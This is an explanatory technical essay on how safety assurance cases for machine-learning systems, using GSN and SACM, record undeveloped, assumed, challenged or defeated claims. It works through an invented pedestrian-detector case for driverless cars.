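# Incomplete arguments in safety assurance cases for machine learning systems

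## Assurance cases and the machine learning claims they must support

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. An assurance case for safety is called a safety case. Safety cases are long established in nuclear power, rail, defence and aerospace, and makers of systems that contain machine learning (ML), such as driverless cars, now write them too. A regulator, a customer or the maker's own management reads the case and decides whether the system may go into service, and sometimes has to do so before the argument is finished.

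Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, divides a case into a claim, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. The argument is the newer part, since older methods mostly list the evidence a developer must produce. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software without explaining why software that meets them is good enough. That approach has an excellent record. Rushby reports that, as of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements. But this record only supports using the approach for similar systems, so the developer of a new kind of system has to explain why the evidence is enough.

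### Who writes the case, and who judges it

The organisation responsible for the system writes the safety case. In British nuclear law this is the "dutyholder", usually the company that runs the site. *Safety cases*, the guide the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors, treats the dutyholder as both the owner and the main user of the case. Some companies name a member of staff as "safety case owner", but the legal responsibility stays with the company. The case must allow for independent review, which may include assessment by the regulator. ONR rewrote the guide in 2026 and said in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it hopes operators will go back to using their cases to run plants safely, instead of producing them mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

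Carmakers are now in a similar position. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation takes a safety-case approach, in which manufacturers must demonstrate that their own systems are safe. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs says Japan's representative described the draft as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. A safety case has no threshold that settles whether a system passes, so the manufacturer has to persuade someone that it is safe.

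Under the international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), readers decide for themselves whether the evidence is sufficient, and a case for a regulator may differ from a case for developers of the same system. The decision a case supports also varies. It may be whether to grant a licence to operate or whether to let a project move to its next stage. ONR, for example, wants confidence that a building's structure will perform its safety function before construction begins.

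Reviewers also examine assurance cases during development. The people who will eventually accept or reject a system can rarely confirm at that stage that an interim conclusion is acceptable, so the realistic aim is for them to see no serious flaw so far. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) calls this a "non-negative" response. (SCSC is the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British non-profit company whose working group maintains the standard.) Review within the developer's organisation is also useful, because the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince.

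### The Goal Structuring Notation

An assurance case can be written in ordinary prose, but readers may struggle to find the argument in a long one. The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, represents the argument as a diagram built from six core types of element.

| Element | Shape | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, worded as a statement that is either true or false |
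| Strategy | Parallelogram | A description of the reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a goal or strategy, or a pointer to it |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked J | The author's reason for using a particular goal or strategy |

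Two kinds of arrow join these elements. SupportedBy, with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to the goals, strategies or solutions that support it, and from a strategy to goals. InContextOf, with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. Loops are not allowed, so a goal cannot support itself directly or indirectly, but it may support several other goals.

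An author who draws SupportedBy arrows from goal G1 to goals G2 and G3 asserts that G2 and G3, if both true, are enough to establish G1. SCSC treats the two arrows as one indivisible step, and does the same when two solutions support one goal. Putting a strategy in between explains the step without changing it. Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole argument below the point where the author attaches them, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

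Rushby reproduces a small example from an earlier edition of the standard. Its top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. A goal beneath it states that all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated, and a strategy divides that goal into one claim per hazard. The claim for hazard H1 is that it has been eliminated, and the evidence is formal verification, a mathematical proof about the design. The claim for H2 is that its probability is below one in a million per year, and the evidence is a fault tree analysis, which works out how individual failures could combine to cause the hazard. The example also includes an assumption that the list of hazards is complete. If the developers overlooked a hazard, the top goal could be false even if every claim beneath it were true.

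Context is the least settled of the six elements. Rushby, drawing on work by Patrick Graydon, gives three readings of a context node labelled "control system definition". The node might mean that the system in operation matches the definition, supply extra information, or just explain a term. On the first reading, it contains a claim that needs support. In the 2021 version, SCSC tells authors not to put evidence in a context node, but a context may still be either a reference or a statement, so some of the ambiguity remains.

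GSN records an argument that its author asserts, and SCSC states that using the notation does not establish the truth of that argument. One of SCSC's examples of a bad argument is that a system is safe because the sky is blue. This argument can be drawn as one goal supported by another without breaking any rule of the notation.

The standards also differ on how strong the support should be. ISO/IEC/IEEE defines an assurance case as offering a "convincing and sound" argument, using "sound" in the logical sense that the premises are all true and the conclusion necessarily follows from them. SCSC describes assurance arguments as generally inductive, meaning that true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. For claims about physical systems, which rely on tests and expert judgement, SCSC's description looks closer to what engineers produce. Reviewers of an inductive argument have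 to judge whether the support is enough, and they can reasonably disagree.

The other widely used notation is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by Adelard. The firm's introduction, *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, describes claims that are true or false, optional arguments that explain the approach to supporting a claim, and references to evidence. These correspond to GSN's goals, strategies and solutions. Rushby finds that the two notations differ mainly in emphasis, with CAE focusing more on the justification of each step and GSN more on the structure of the whole argument.

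### Why learned behaviour strains the method

Developers of conventional safety-critical software write down what the program must do, refine this into detailed specifications and then into code, and check each level against the one above. A claim like "the code meets its requirements" therefore refers to written requirements. The proof that eliminated hazard H1 also needs a written requirement, because a proof about software always shows that the software satisfies some stated condition.

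ML developers replace much of that text with data. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, supervised learning. The developers collect a training set of *n* pairs, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ). For a camera system, each *x* is an image and each *y* is a label, typically assigned by a person. The developers assume that some unknown function *f* turns images into correct labels. They can't program *f* directly, because a single high-definition frame contains more than six million values and nobody knows how to write out *f* for inputs like that. Instead, they look for a function *h* that approximates *f*, adjusting the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far *h* is from *f* on the examples.

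There is no full specification to verify the model *h* against. Developers have written requirements, perhaps that the system must detect a person at a certain distance, but only examples define what counts as a person in an image. Developers keep back some labelled images as a test set and measure how often the model gets them right. The safety claim, though, is mostly about images that nobody has collected yet. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a road-sign detector and accept that a complete set of possible inputs cannot be collected for a camera in the open world.

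An accuracy figure also doesn't measure the consequences of errors. The road-sign detector might miss a stop sign, so that the car enters a junction at speed. It might recognise a sign correctly but get its position wrong, causing the car to stop on a motorway for a sign that applies only to the exit. It might read 30 mph as 60. How much each mistake matters depends on the rest of the vehicle and on where it drives. Paterson and colleagues therefore separate safety claims from performance claims, and hold that a safety claim makes sense only for a particular system in a particular environment.

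Eriksson's *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), a study of the European Union's approval rules for automated driving systems, starts from the premise that laboratory work cannot fully verify how these systems behave in real conditions. European regulators have responded in part by extending their scrutiny to public roads and to the period after sale. The new UN rules similarly require manufacturers to continuously monitor and report real-world performance, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A safety case for such a system will therefore tend to include a claim about how it will perform in use, and the best evidence for that claim arrives after approval.

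### The running example: a pedestrian detector

In this invented example, a carmaker seeks approval for a pedestrian detector, an ML component that finds people in camera images so that the car can brake for them. Its operating domain, the conditions in which the maker claims it is safe, is city streets at up to 50 km/h in all the city's weather, including fog and snow. The maker had few images of fog and snow and used all of them for training, so the test set has only dry and rainy days.

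| Label | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe in its operating domain | G2, G3, G4 and G5 |
| G2 | The detector's safety requirements are adequate | Evidence: a review that traces each requirement to a hazard of the car |
| G3 | The training data are adequate | Evidence: an audit of the images and their labels |
| G4 | The model meets its safety requirements | G6 and G7 |
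| G5 | The detector's performance holds after deployment | None |
| G6 | The model is accurate enough on the test set | Evidence: a test report |
| G7 | The model is robust in weather absent from the test set | None |

GSN represents these seven claims as rectangles. The description of the operating domain is a context attached to G1. A strategy under G1 could be "argument over the stages of the detector's development and use", a division that roughly follows AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring ML components. The review, the audit and the test report are circles under G2, G3 and G6 respectively. G1 and G4 have no evidence of their own and need none, because other goals support them. G5 and G7 have nothing beneath them, which GSN marks with a small hollow diamond.

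The maker asserts that G6 and G7 together would establish G4. A test report therefore does not sufficiently support G4, however high the accuracy, because the report does not cover fog or snow.

G7 and G5 are empty for different reasons. The maker could support G7 before launch by waiting for winter, collecting new images and running the test again, though this would cause a delay. G5 is harder to support because it concerns streets, seasons and perhaps clothing fashions that the detector has not yet been exposed to. The maker could still provide some support by placing a monitoring plan under G5, since ISO/IEC/IEEE allows a description of the preparations for collecting field data to count as evidence. The plan would show that the maker is ready to measure performance on the road, but not what the results will be.

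## How GSN marks undeveloped and uninstantiated elements

G5 and G7, the two unsupported claims in the pedestrian detector's case, each carry a hollow diamond, one of several GSN marks for unfinished parts of a diagram. The rules for these marks are in Version 3 of the GSN standard, which SCSC published on 4 May 2021. It still appears to be the latest version. Adelard's *Goal structuring notation*, a page about the firm's GSN drawing software, lists it as such, and as of mid-2026 SCSC's *Assurance Cases Working Group (ACWG)*, the page of the group that maintains the standard, had no announcement of a successor. Most of the marks are the same in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018), but a few rules differ.

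### The marks and where they attach

An element is undeveloped if it has nothing beneath it, and uninstantiated if its wording is still general and needs specifics filled in. GSN has a mark for each, one for elements that are both, and another for goals that a separate argument will support.

| Mark | Position | Attaches to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow diamond ("undeveloped") | Bottom centre of the element | Goals and strategies | The author has not developed this line of argument |
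| Triangle ("uninstantiated") | Bottom centre of the element | Any element | The author still has to replace general wording with specifics |
| Diamond and triangle overlaid | Bottom centre of the element | Goals and strategies | The element needs both specifics and further argument |
| "To be supported by contract" | Centred immediately below the goal | Goals only | Support should come from another part of the case, through a link that the author has not yet named |

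SCSC doesn't explain why the diamond is limited to goals and strategies, but the limit fits the rules for arrows. SupportedBy arrows start only from goals and strategies, so no other element can have an argument beneath it.

A diamond on a strategy means the author has chosen a way of arguing but hasn't yet written the claims. For example, the carmaker could add the strategy "argument over monitoring of the detector in service" under G5 and put the diamond there instead of on G5. A reviewer would then know what kind of argument to expect, but G5 would have no more support than before.

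The triangle symbol comes from patterns, which are reusable arguments that leave the details of any particular system blank. The blanks appear in curly brackets, as in "{Hazard H} has been sufficiently mitigated". *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example about the software in a heating system. In the finished argument, the top claim is that the system is safe at all times. Beneath it are a claim about the control function, supported by a simulation; a claim about the monitoring function, supported by tests; and a claim that the two are independent, supported by a formal proof.

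In the pattern behind this argument, a single goal stands in for the claims about control and monitoring. It carries the overlaid triangle and diamond because its wording contains blanks and it has nothing beneath it. An author removes the triangle by filling in the blanks once for each function, then removes the diamond by adding the simulation and the tests.

The contract mark is for arguments split into modules, perhaps because different companies write different parts. A contract records how goals in one module support a goal in another. If the carmaker bought its training data from a supplier that wrote its own argument about data quality, G3 could carry this mark until someone drew up the contract. Whoever did so would have to check that the two arguments apply in the same conditions. SCSC gives the example of a goal that must hold seven days a week, which an argument limited to Monday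 to Friday can't support. Similarly, a supplier's argument about images taken in dry weather wouldn't be enough for G3.

A goal can't carry both the contract mark and the diamond. SCSC doesn't explain this rule, but another of its rules suggests the reason. A goal supported through a contract must not also have supporting goals in its own module, so a diamond would indicate an argument still to come where the rules don't allow one. The contract mark can be combined with a triangle, and SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a summary of the changes in Version 3, lists a new symbol for that combination.

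### Two similar symbols with other meanings

In a pattern, a *solid* diamond on the arrows below a goal shows a choice between several ways of supporting the goal, not a missing argument. A label such as "1 of 3" shows how many to choose. Without a label, anyone using the pattern may choose one or more of the alternatives. Version 2 calls this symbol an "option". SCSC renamed it in Version 3 to correct a confusion in earlier versions between choices and optional branches, which are marked with a hollow ball.

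The other similar symbol is a *shaded* triangle, which means the argument continues on another diagram. It takes up about a third of the element's top or bottom edge, and an exact copy of the element should appear on the other diagram. Version 2 let authors invent their own symbol for this.

Mistaking an uninstantiated triangle for a shaded one could badly mislead a reviewer, who will assume that the rest of the argument exists on another page. The reviewer can check by looking for the copy of the element.

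### Work in progress, or a decision to stop?

SCSC defines the diamond twice, in neighbouring rows of one table, and the definitions differ slightly. The diamond itself shows that a line of argument "has not been developed", while a goal marked with it is a claim "intentionally left undeveloped in the argument". Both wordings were already in Version 2.

G5 and G7 look the same on the diagram, but different wordings fit them. The earlier wording, which describes the state of the work, fits G7 if the carmaker plans to run the missing tests next winter. The wording about intention fits G5 better, since the carmaker has decided to seek approval even though it can't measure performance on the road before launch.

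Elsewhere in Version 3, the diamond is described more like a mark for a draft in progress. SCSC says an element with the overlaid mark "requires" further development, and calls the diamond the "to be developed" annotation in the rule about contracts.

The definitions can be reconciled if "intentionally" means only that the author knows the goal is empty and hasn't simply forgotten it. This is probably the safest interpretation for a reviewer, and it still gives the diamond some value, because an empty goal without one could be an oversight. But under this interpretation, the diamond doesn't show whether anyone plans to develop the goal. A regulator will ask when the evidence is coming or why the maker stopped, depending on whether they take the diamond as work in progress or as a decision.

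Software developers face the same kind of problem. The German research institute fortiss produced OntoGSN, a machine-readable version of the standard, by converting Version 3 sentence by sentence into formal definitions and rules. According to fortiss' *Development Notes*, this "inevitably involves some degree of interpretation". A program can easily check whether a goal has anything beneath it, but it can't determine from the diagram what the author intended.

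### Which marks can stay in a delivered case

SCSC tells authors to remove or instantiate all pattern elements before they deliver the final version of an argument. This covers triangles, overlaid marks, solid choice diamonds, and the balls that stand for repeated or optional branches. The rule begins "it is important to ensure", which sounds weaker than the "shall" that SCSC uses elsewhere, such as in its ban on loops. But SCSC later calls the rule an "obligation", so authors should probably treat it as one.

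This rule does not apply to the plain hollow diamond, because the diamond belongs to the core notation rather than the part of the standard about patterns. When an author fills in the blanks in a goal with the overlaid mark, they must remove the triangle but can keep the diamond.

Oddly, whether a carmaker may deliver an argument with a gap can depend on how it draws the gap. The carmaker here has no winter test report. It could put only a diamond on G7, or it could draw a solution under G7 that reads "{report on winter tests}", with a triangle to show that the actual report has yet to replace the placeholder. The drawing with the placeholder is more informative because it tells the reader what evidence to expect, but the carmaker is not allowed to deliver it.

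The contract mark is not a pattern element in either version, and SCSC explicitly lets authors leave it in place. Authors who do so must define the support at a higher level, in the diagram that shows how the modules fit together.

#### The exception for templates

Version 3 introduced one exception to the removal rule. When an argument repeats the same structure many times, perhaps once for each hazard, an author may avoid drawing pages of copies by delivering a template, a single diagram with its blanks still in place, and a table of the values that go into them.

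A published template must not contain any hollow diamonds. Every branch has to end in evidence or in an element developed elsewhere. SCSC doesn't give a reason, but an obvious one is that if a template covers 40 hazards, one diamond could stand for 40 unsupported claims.

The ban doesn't prevent gaps in the table. SCSC gives the example of a partly filled table for aircraft software. The fuel control software has two hazards, fuel starvation and fuel exhaustion, and the table lists how the software could contribute to each. The brake control software has three hazards, which are veering off the runway, overrunning it, and a fire from overheated brakes, but the software's contribution to each is marked "TBD". SCSC accepts such entries while the author is still working on the argument but considers them invalid in a published one. It also warns that a reader may be unable to tell whether a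 blank row is deliberate or an oversight. Anyone reviewing a template therefore has to check the table as carefully as the diagram.

#### Ordinary cases

SCSC's guidance, which isn't binding, doesn't prohibit delivering a non-template case that still contains diamonds, but two passages come close. One concerns an older GSN symbol, now discouraged, which shows that the author has yet to choose a strategy. SCSC writes that such a choice should never appear in a final argument. The other is a worked example about challenges to an argument, in which reviewers reject the reasoning beneath a goal but still believe the goal itself. SCSC remarks that the final version would need to resolve the missing support, but doesn't make this a general rule.

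SCSC asks authors to reflect the true state of the evidence and reasoning at the time of writing. An author who deletes an awkward goal to get rid of the diamond marking it as undeveloped misrepresents that state. Where a challenge has invalidated part of an argument, SCSC allows the author to fix the argument or acknowledge the shortfall in some other way, for example by adding safety measures.

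SCSC probably meant to let an author deliver an ordinary case with diamonds in it, and to leave whoever approves the system to decide whether the diamonds are acceptable. Its explicit ban for templates suggests that it would have written a general ban if it had wanted one. However, SCSC may have thought a general ban was too obvious to write down, since its introduction to GSN states that claims should ultimately rest on evidence.

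#### Cases that software completes later

The delivery rules also depend on there being a final version. Calinescu and colleagues describe systems that may not have one, because their software reconfigures itself while it runs. Under their method, developers produce a partial assurance case before deployment. The system then generates the remaining evidence automatically when it first selects a configuration and after later changes.

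One example is an unmanned underwater vehicle that measures properties of the ocean, such as temperature or salinity. It must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. If a sensor fails, the software looks for a new combination of speed and active sensors that meets both requirements. If it can't find one within two seconds of a change in the sensors' measurement rates, the vehicle must stop.

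The developers can't supply all the evidence in advance because they don't know which sensors will fail. Whether this case breaks SCSC's rule depends on which version counts as final. If it is the version at deployment, the developers have delivered an argument with blanks in it. If it is the one the running system completes, it changes every time the vehicle reconfigures itself. SCSC doesn't address this situation. The rule that stops the vehicle at least limits the danger when the software has no suitable configuration.

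### Weakening a claim when the evidence is missing

Authors who work downwards from the top claim often find, near the bottom, that they can't support what they have written. Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist. More often, according to SCSC, it exists but doesn't fully cover the claim. SCSC's advice for this situation makes no mention of the diamond. The author should instead:

1. Search for more evidence.
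2. If the search fails, work out what claim the existing evidence does support.
3. Reword the claim directly above the evidence to match, by making it less specific or limiting its scope.
4. Go back up the diagram and check every claim that depends on the reworded one, weakening it where necessary.

SCSC gives similar advice to authors who work upwards from the evidence. If the evidence is incomplete or comes from a different version of the system, they should acknowledge its limits and claim only what it supports.

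Suppose the carmaker follows this advice for G7 and a search finds no new images of fog or snow. The only test evidence is then the report under G6, so no claim remains for G7.

| Part of the case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | The model is robust in weather absent from the test set | Deleted |
| G4 | The model meets its safety requirements | The model meets its safety requirements in dry and rainy weather |
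| Operating domain | City streets at up to 50 km/h in all the city's weather, including fog and snow | City streets at up to 50 km/h in dry and rainy weather |
| G1 | The pedestrian detector is acceptably safe in its operating domain | Same wording, with the narrower operating domain |

The diamond on G7 is gone, and the argument now matches the test report. G1 is now a much weaker claim because the context attached to it has changed, but its wording is the same. A manager who compares only the top goals of the two versions won't see any difference.

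The narrower case also needs a new claim, that the car does not rely on the detector in fog or snow. That claim needs support, perhaps from tests of a system that recognises fog and hands control back to the driver. If nobody has run those tests, the new claim also gets a diamond. The maker has then replaced one undeveloped claim with another, although the new one may be easier to support.

SCSC notes that reviewers may reject an argument if its scope is too narrow, and gives the deliberately silly example "The system is safe on Tuesdays". A pedestrian detector approved only for dry and rainy days has a more reasonable scope, but it might not be very useful to a city with long winters.

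G5 is harder to weaken. A monitoring plan could support the weaker claim that the maker will notice and respond to a fall in performance. The author would then have to return to G1 and ask whether the detector is still acceptably safe between the fall and the response.

This advice is hard to reconcile with the definition of an undeveloped goal as "intentionally left". If authors have to reword every claim they can't support, it's unclear when they would deliver a claim marked as undeveloped with a diamond. They would most likely do so when they expect the evidence to arrive later and the reader has agreed to wait. Otherwise, SCSC seems to prefer that they make a weaker claim.

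Weakening the claim is safer for readers who only look at the top of the diagram, because they won't conclude that the detector works in snow. Keeping the original claim and marking it with a diamond is more useful to readers who care about snow, because they can see what the maker wanted to claim and that it lacks support. An author who weakens the claim could still show some of this information by listing the excluded conditions in the context.

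### Marking up the pedestrian detector

Suppose the carmaker built its case from a pattern and keeps its original claims. G7 would then go through three stages.

| Stage | Wording of G7 | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | {Model} is robust in {conditions absent from the test set} | Diamond and triangle overlaid |
| After the maker fills in the blanks | The model is robust in weather absent from the test set | Hollow diamond |
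| After successful winter tests | The model is robust in weather absent from the test set | None, with a test report beneath |

If the maker seeks approval before winter, it delivers the case at the middle stage. G5 and G7 have diamonds. The other goals have no marks, even though G4 depends on G7 and G1 depends on all the others. An author puts the diamond where the argument stops, and SCSC has no mark for a goal whose support is incomplete further down. A reviewer who looks at G1 and the four goals beneath it will see the diamond on G5 but could easily miss the one on G7.

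Even a reviewer who finds both diamonds learns very little from them. To decide whether the gaps are acceptable, the reviewer would want at least the following information, none of which the mark includes.

| | G5: performance holds after deployment | G7: robust in weather absent from the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the gap | The evidence comes from cars in use | The maker used all its images of fog and snow for training |
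| Owner | Fleet monitoring team | Testing team |
| Due date | First report six months after launch, then continuing | End of next winter |
| Importance | Affects all driving | Affects driving in fog and snow |

The number of diamonds in a diagram is a poor guide to their importance. If the author split G7 into one goal for fog and another for snow, the diagram would have three diamonds instead of two, with the same evidence. A diamond's position is a slightly better guide, since one near the top usually marks a larger missing piece of argument. In the extreme case, the diagram contains only G1 with a diamond, and the whole supporting argument is missing.

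GSN has no obvious place for the missing details either. A justification explains why a goal is included, not why it lacks support. In its worked example, about an industrial press, SCSC adds a note to the diagram that reads "More explanation required here". For challenges to an argument, SCSC suggests recording the reasoning in the text accompanying the diagram. It doesn't suggest this for diamonds, but the same approach would work.

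The simplest solution is probably a separate log of open claims, with one row for each diamond. Version 3 makes this easier because every element must now have an identifier that is unique within its module. Identifiers were optional in Version 2, so a log might have had to refer to a goal by its wording, which could change.

Authors who use modules already produce something close to such a log. Each module has an interface that lists what it provides to other modules and what it requires from them. By default, the interface includes the goals that still require support, along with their contexts and assumptions. If the detector's argument were one module in the case for the whole car, the team responsible for the car could find the module's open goals there without going through the diagram. They would still have to ask who was working on each goal and when it would be finished.

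## Undeveloped claims, assumptions, doubts and defeated claims

The carmaker has no evidence for G7, the claim that its pedestrian detector is robust in weather absent from the test set. It could leave the claim undeveloped, assume it is true, record a specific doubt about it, or argue that the remaining risk is small enough to accept. If winter tests went badly, it would have to concede that G7 is false. The carmaker makes a different commitment in each case, so a reviewer should ask different questions.

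| State of the claim | What the author is committed to | What a reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet argued | The argument needs this claim, and its support is missing | What evidence would support it, and when will it arrive? |
| Taken as true | The claim is true, and the argument relies on it | Why believe it, and what happens if it is false? |
| Called into question | There is a reason to hesitate, and someone has to investigate it | What would settle the doubt? |
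| Shown false | The claim can't stand, so the argument or the system has to change | What else relied on it? |
| Left open as an accepted risk | The doubt is unresolved but small enough to tolerate | Who decided that, and how likely and how serious is the harm? |

A maker that leaves G7 undeveloped is telling readers not to rely on it yet, while a maker that assumes G7 is asking them to rely on it without evidence. Undeveloped claims and assumptions are easy to confuse because neither has anything beneath it in the argument, and SCSC uses the word "intentionally" in defining both.

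### The six declarations in SACM

The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (SACM) has the most explicit vocabulary for these states. It is a standard from the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, for storing assurance cases as data that different software tools can exchange. OMG lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the latest formal version. It published a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026, for information only.

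In version 2.3, every claim has exactly one of six declarations.

| Declaration | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| asserted (the default) | The author puts the claim forward, and readers should expect support for it | G4, which rests on G6 and G7 |
| needsSupport | The author has yet to provide further argument or evidence | G7 before the winter tests |
| assumed | The author takes the claim as true instead of supporting it | "The brakes respond within the time in their specification" |
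| axiomatic | The claim is true in itself and needs no further argument | "A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres per second" |
| defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument has defeated the claim | G7 after a failed winter test |
| asCited | The claim cites another claim and takes its state from there | G1, as cited in the safety case for the whole car |

If an author forgets to support a claim in SACM, the claim will be *asserted* by default. OMG notes that such a claim may be part of an incomplete structure. A claim that still needs support can therefore be declared either *asserted* or *needsSupport*, and only *needsSupport* shows that the author knows about the gap.

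An author who marks a claim as *assumed* or *axiomatic* doesn't have to support it. OMG doesn't say much about the difference, but an axiomatic claim presumably should be one that can't be false, such as a definition or arithmetic. A claim about the car's brakes could be false, so it is never axiomatic, however confident the engineers are.

Since a claim has only one declaration at a time, the maker can't mark G7 as both assumed and needing support. This could be awkward if the maker wants to proceed as though G7 were true while the testing team waits for snow.

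The declarations also apply to the links between claims. Suppose the maker had good evidence for G6 and G7 but hadn't shown that the two together are enough for G4. In SACM, the maker could mark the inference itself as needing support, whereas in GSN the diamond can't go on an arrow.

None of the six declarations represents a doubt under investigation or an accepted risk. An author can express a doubt as a separate claim with a "counter" relationship to the claim in doubt, but has to use some other means, perhaps a note, to record that a risk has been accepted.

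Placeholders have their own flag, isAbstract, which is independent of the declaration. The flag shows whether the wording is still general, and the declaration shows the state of the support. The pattern version of G7, "{Model} is robust in {conditions absent from the test set}", would be abstract and marked needsSupport. When the maker fills in the blanks, it turns off the flag but leaves the declaration unchanged. SACM's graphical notation has a separate symbol for each declaration and uses dashed lines for abstract elements. An author can also attach constraints to a placeholder, for example that the conditions must include all the weather in the operating domain.

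### The 2011 request to accommodate incomplete cases

In May 2011, before the first formal version of SACM, Samuel Redwine of the American research organisation MITRE asked OMG to make the standard accommodate unfinished cases, because he expected developers and maintainers to pass them to each other regularly (*Assurance Cases under development or Incomplete*, Redwine 2011). He pointed out that early in the work an author may not know whether one claim supports or challenges another. He also suggested a way to record the options still under consideration and, optionally, their effects.

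OMG closed the request with no change, saying that the redesign for version 2.0 had dealt with it. Its reasons were that people can always exchange incomplete models, that the new isAbstract flag lets them mark any part of a model as a placeholder, and that they can record a status such as "Agreed / Confirmed / Rejected" in a tagged value.

OMG lets users attach tagged values, which are pairs of a name and a value, to any element. These could record an owner and a due date, which GSN's diamonds have no room for. The carmaker could attach "owner: testing team" and "due: end of next winter" to G7. But OMG doesn't prescribe the names. It suggests that users could agree on a shared vocabulary, and until they do, a regulator's software may not recognise the carmaker's tags.

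Most of what Redwine asked for now exists, but only in a general-purpose form. An author who is still deciding whether evidence supports or challenges a claim has to improvise with placeholders and tags.

### Translating GSN's marks into SACM

Wei, Kelly and colleagues, who had worked on both standards, published a mapping from GSN to SACM 2.0 in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019). GSN has changed since then, and the closest matches for the marks in its Version 3 are probably the following.

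| GSN | Closest match in SACM | What the translation loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hollow diamond on a goal | needsSupport | The possibility that the author has stopped for good |
| Hollow diamond on a strategy | needsSupport on the goal above it | The exact point where the argument stops |
| Triangle | isAbstract | Little |
| Diamond and triangle overlaid | isAbstract and needsSupport | Little |
| "To be supported by contract" | needsSupport | The fact that support should come from another module |
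| Assumption | assumed | Little |
| Challenges arrow | Counter relationship | Little |
| Defeated cross | defeated | Little |

The most important loss concerns the plain diamond. GSN doesn't specify whether a diamond marks work in progress or a decision to stop, but OMG defines needsSupport as meaning that further argument "has yet to be provided". That is accurate for G7 if the maker plans winter tests. If the maker has decided to argue no further for G5, needsSupport would wrongly imply that more argument is coming. Software can't distinguish the two situations, so whoever converts the case has to ask its author.

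Translation in the other direction also loses information. GSN has no mark for an axiomatic claim, so the arithmetic about the car's speed would probably become an assumption, which would make the arithmetic look weaker than it is.

### Challenges and defeated elements in GSN

Wei and colleagues list counter-arguments among the features that SACM offered and GSN and CAE did not. GSN has supported them since 2021, when SCSC added two marks for disputes. The first, called Challenges, is a dashed arrow with an open head. It runs from a goal or solution to any element or any other arrow which that goal or solution disputes. The second is a large cross over an element or arrow, which marks it as defeated.

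A reviewer might challenge G7 by drawing the goal "The model misses pedestrians in snow" and pointing it at G7. SCSC considers such a challenge complete only when the reviewer has supported it with an argument and evidence. The maker can challenge this goal in turn, and if that second challenge succeeds, G7 is valid again.

Reviewers also have to challenge the right part of the argument. SCSC warns that it is easy to challenge a piece of evidence when the fault is in what the author infers from it. The test report under G6 is good evidence about dry and rainy days. If the maker cited it as proof that the detector works in fog, the reviewer should challenge the arrow between G6 and the report rather than the report itself. When several goals jointly support another, no single arrow represents the inference, so the reviewer has to challenge the strategy, adding one if the diagram has none.

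Defeating an inference doesn't show that its conclusion is false, so a goal may still be true after reviewers reject the argument beneath it. The goal is then effectively undeveloped, although SCSC doesn't tell the author to mark it with a diamond.

Readers may find it hard to tell from the diagram how far a dispute has got. In SCSC's example process, a challenge defeats its target from when it is drawn until it is countered. But SCSC also allows a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt to be resolved later. A cross on G7 could therefore mean that the maker has conceded the point, or only that nobody has answered the challenge yet. If someone counters the challenge successfully, the cross comes off G7 and another goes on the dashed arrow.

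Finished cases can also be unclear. SCSC lets authors keep resolved challenges, marked with crosses, to show that the debate took place. It says that unresolved defeaters in a finished case "may represent residual doubts that have been accepted", but GSN has no mark for acceptance. A reviewer who finds an unresolved challenge to G7 needs the accompanying text to find out whether anyone accepted the doubt.

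### Doubts and residual risks in Assurance 2.0

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) separates these situations more clearly. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building assurance cases with near-deductive arguments and a recorded search for defeaters, which are reasons why part of a case may be wrong. A doubt is a defeater that nobody has investigated yet, and it can be as vague as "I think there is something wrong here". The method's software shows it as a red oval pointing at the suspect part of the case.

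What happens next depends on the investigation:

- If the doubt turns out to be baseless, the defeater is *refuted*. It can stay in the case as commentary for later readers who have the same worry.
- If the doubt is justified, the defeater is *sustained*, and the developers have to change the case and possibly the system. They can then mark the defeater as *addressed* and describe the problem and the fix.
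- If the doubt is justified but the danger is small, the developers can accept it as a *residual risk*. They have to explain why the risk is tolerable, considering both its likelihood and its impact.

Bloomfield and colleagues classify each claim as true, false or unsupported. A sustained defeater usually leaves its target unsupported rather than false, because it may only show that the existing argument isn't good enough. For example, the winter test might have used too few images, which would be a reason to distrust G7 but wouldn't show that the detector fails in snow. A claim becomes false only if evidence contradicts it or someone sustains a defeater that states its exact negation.

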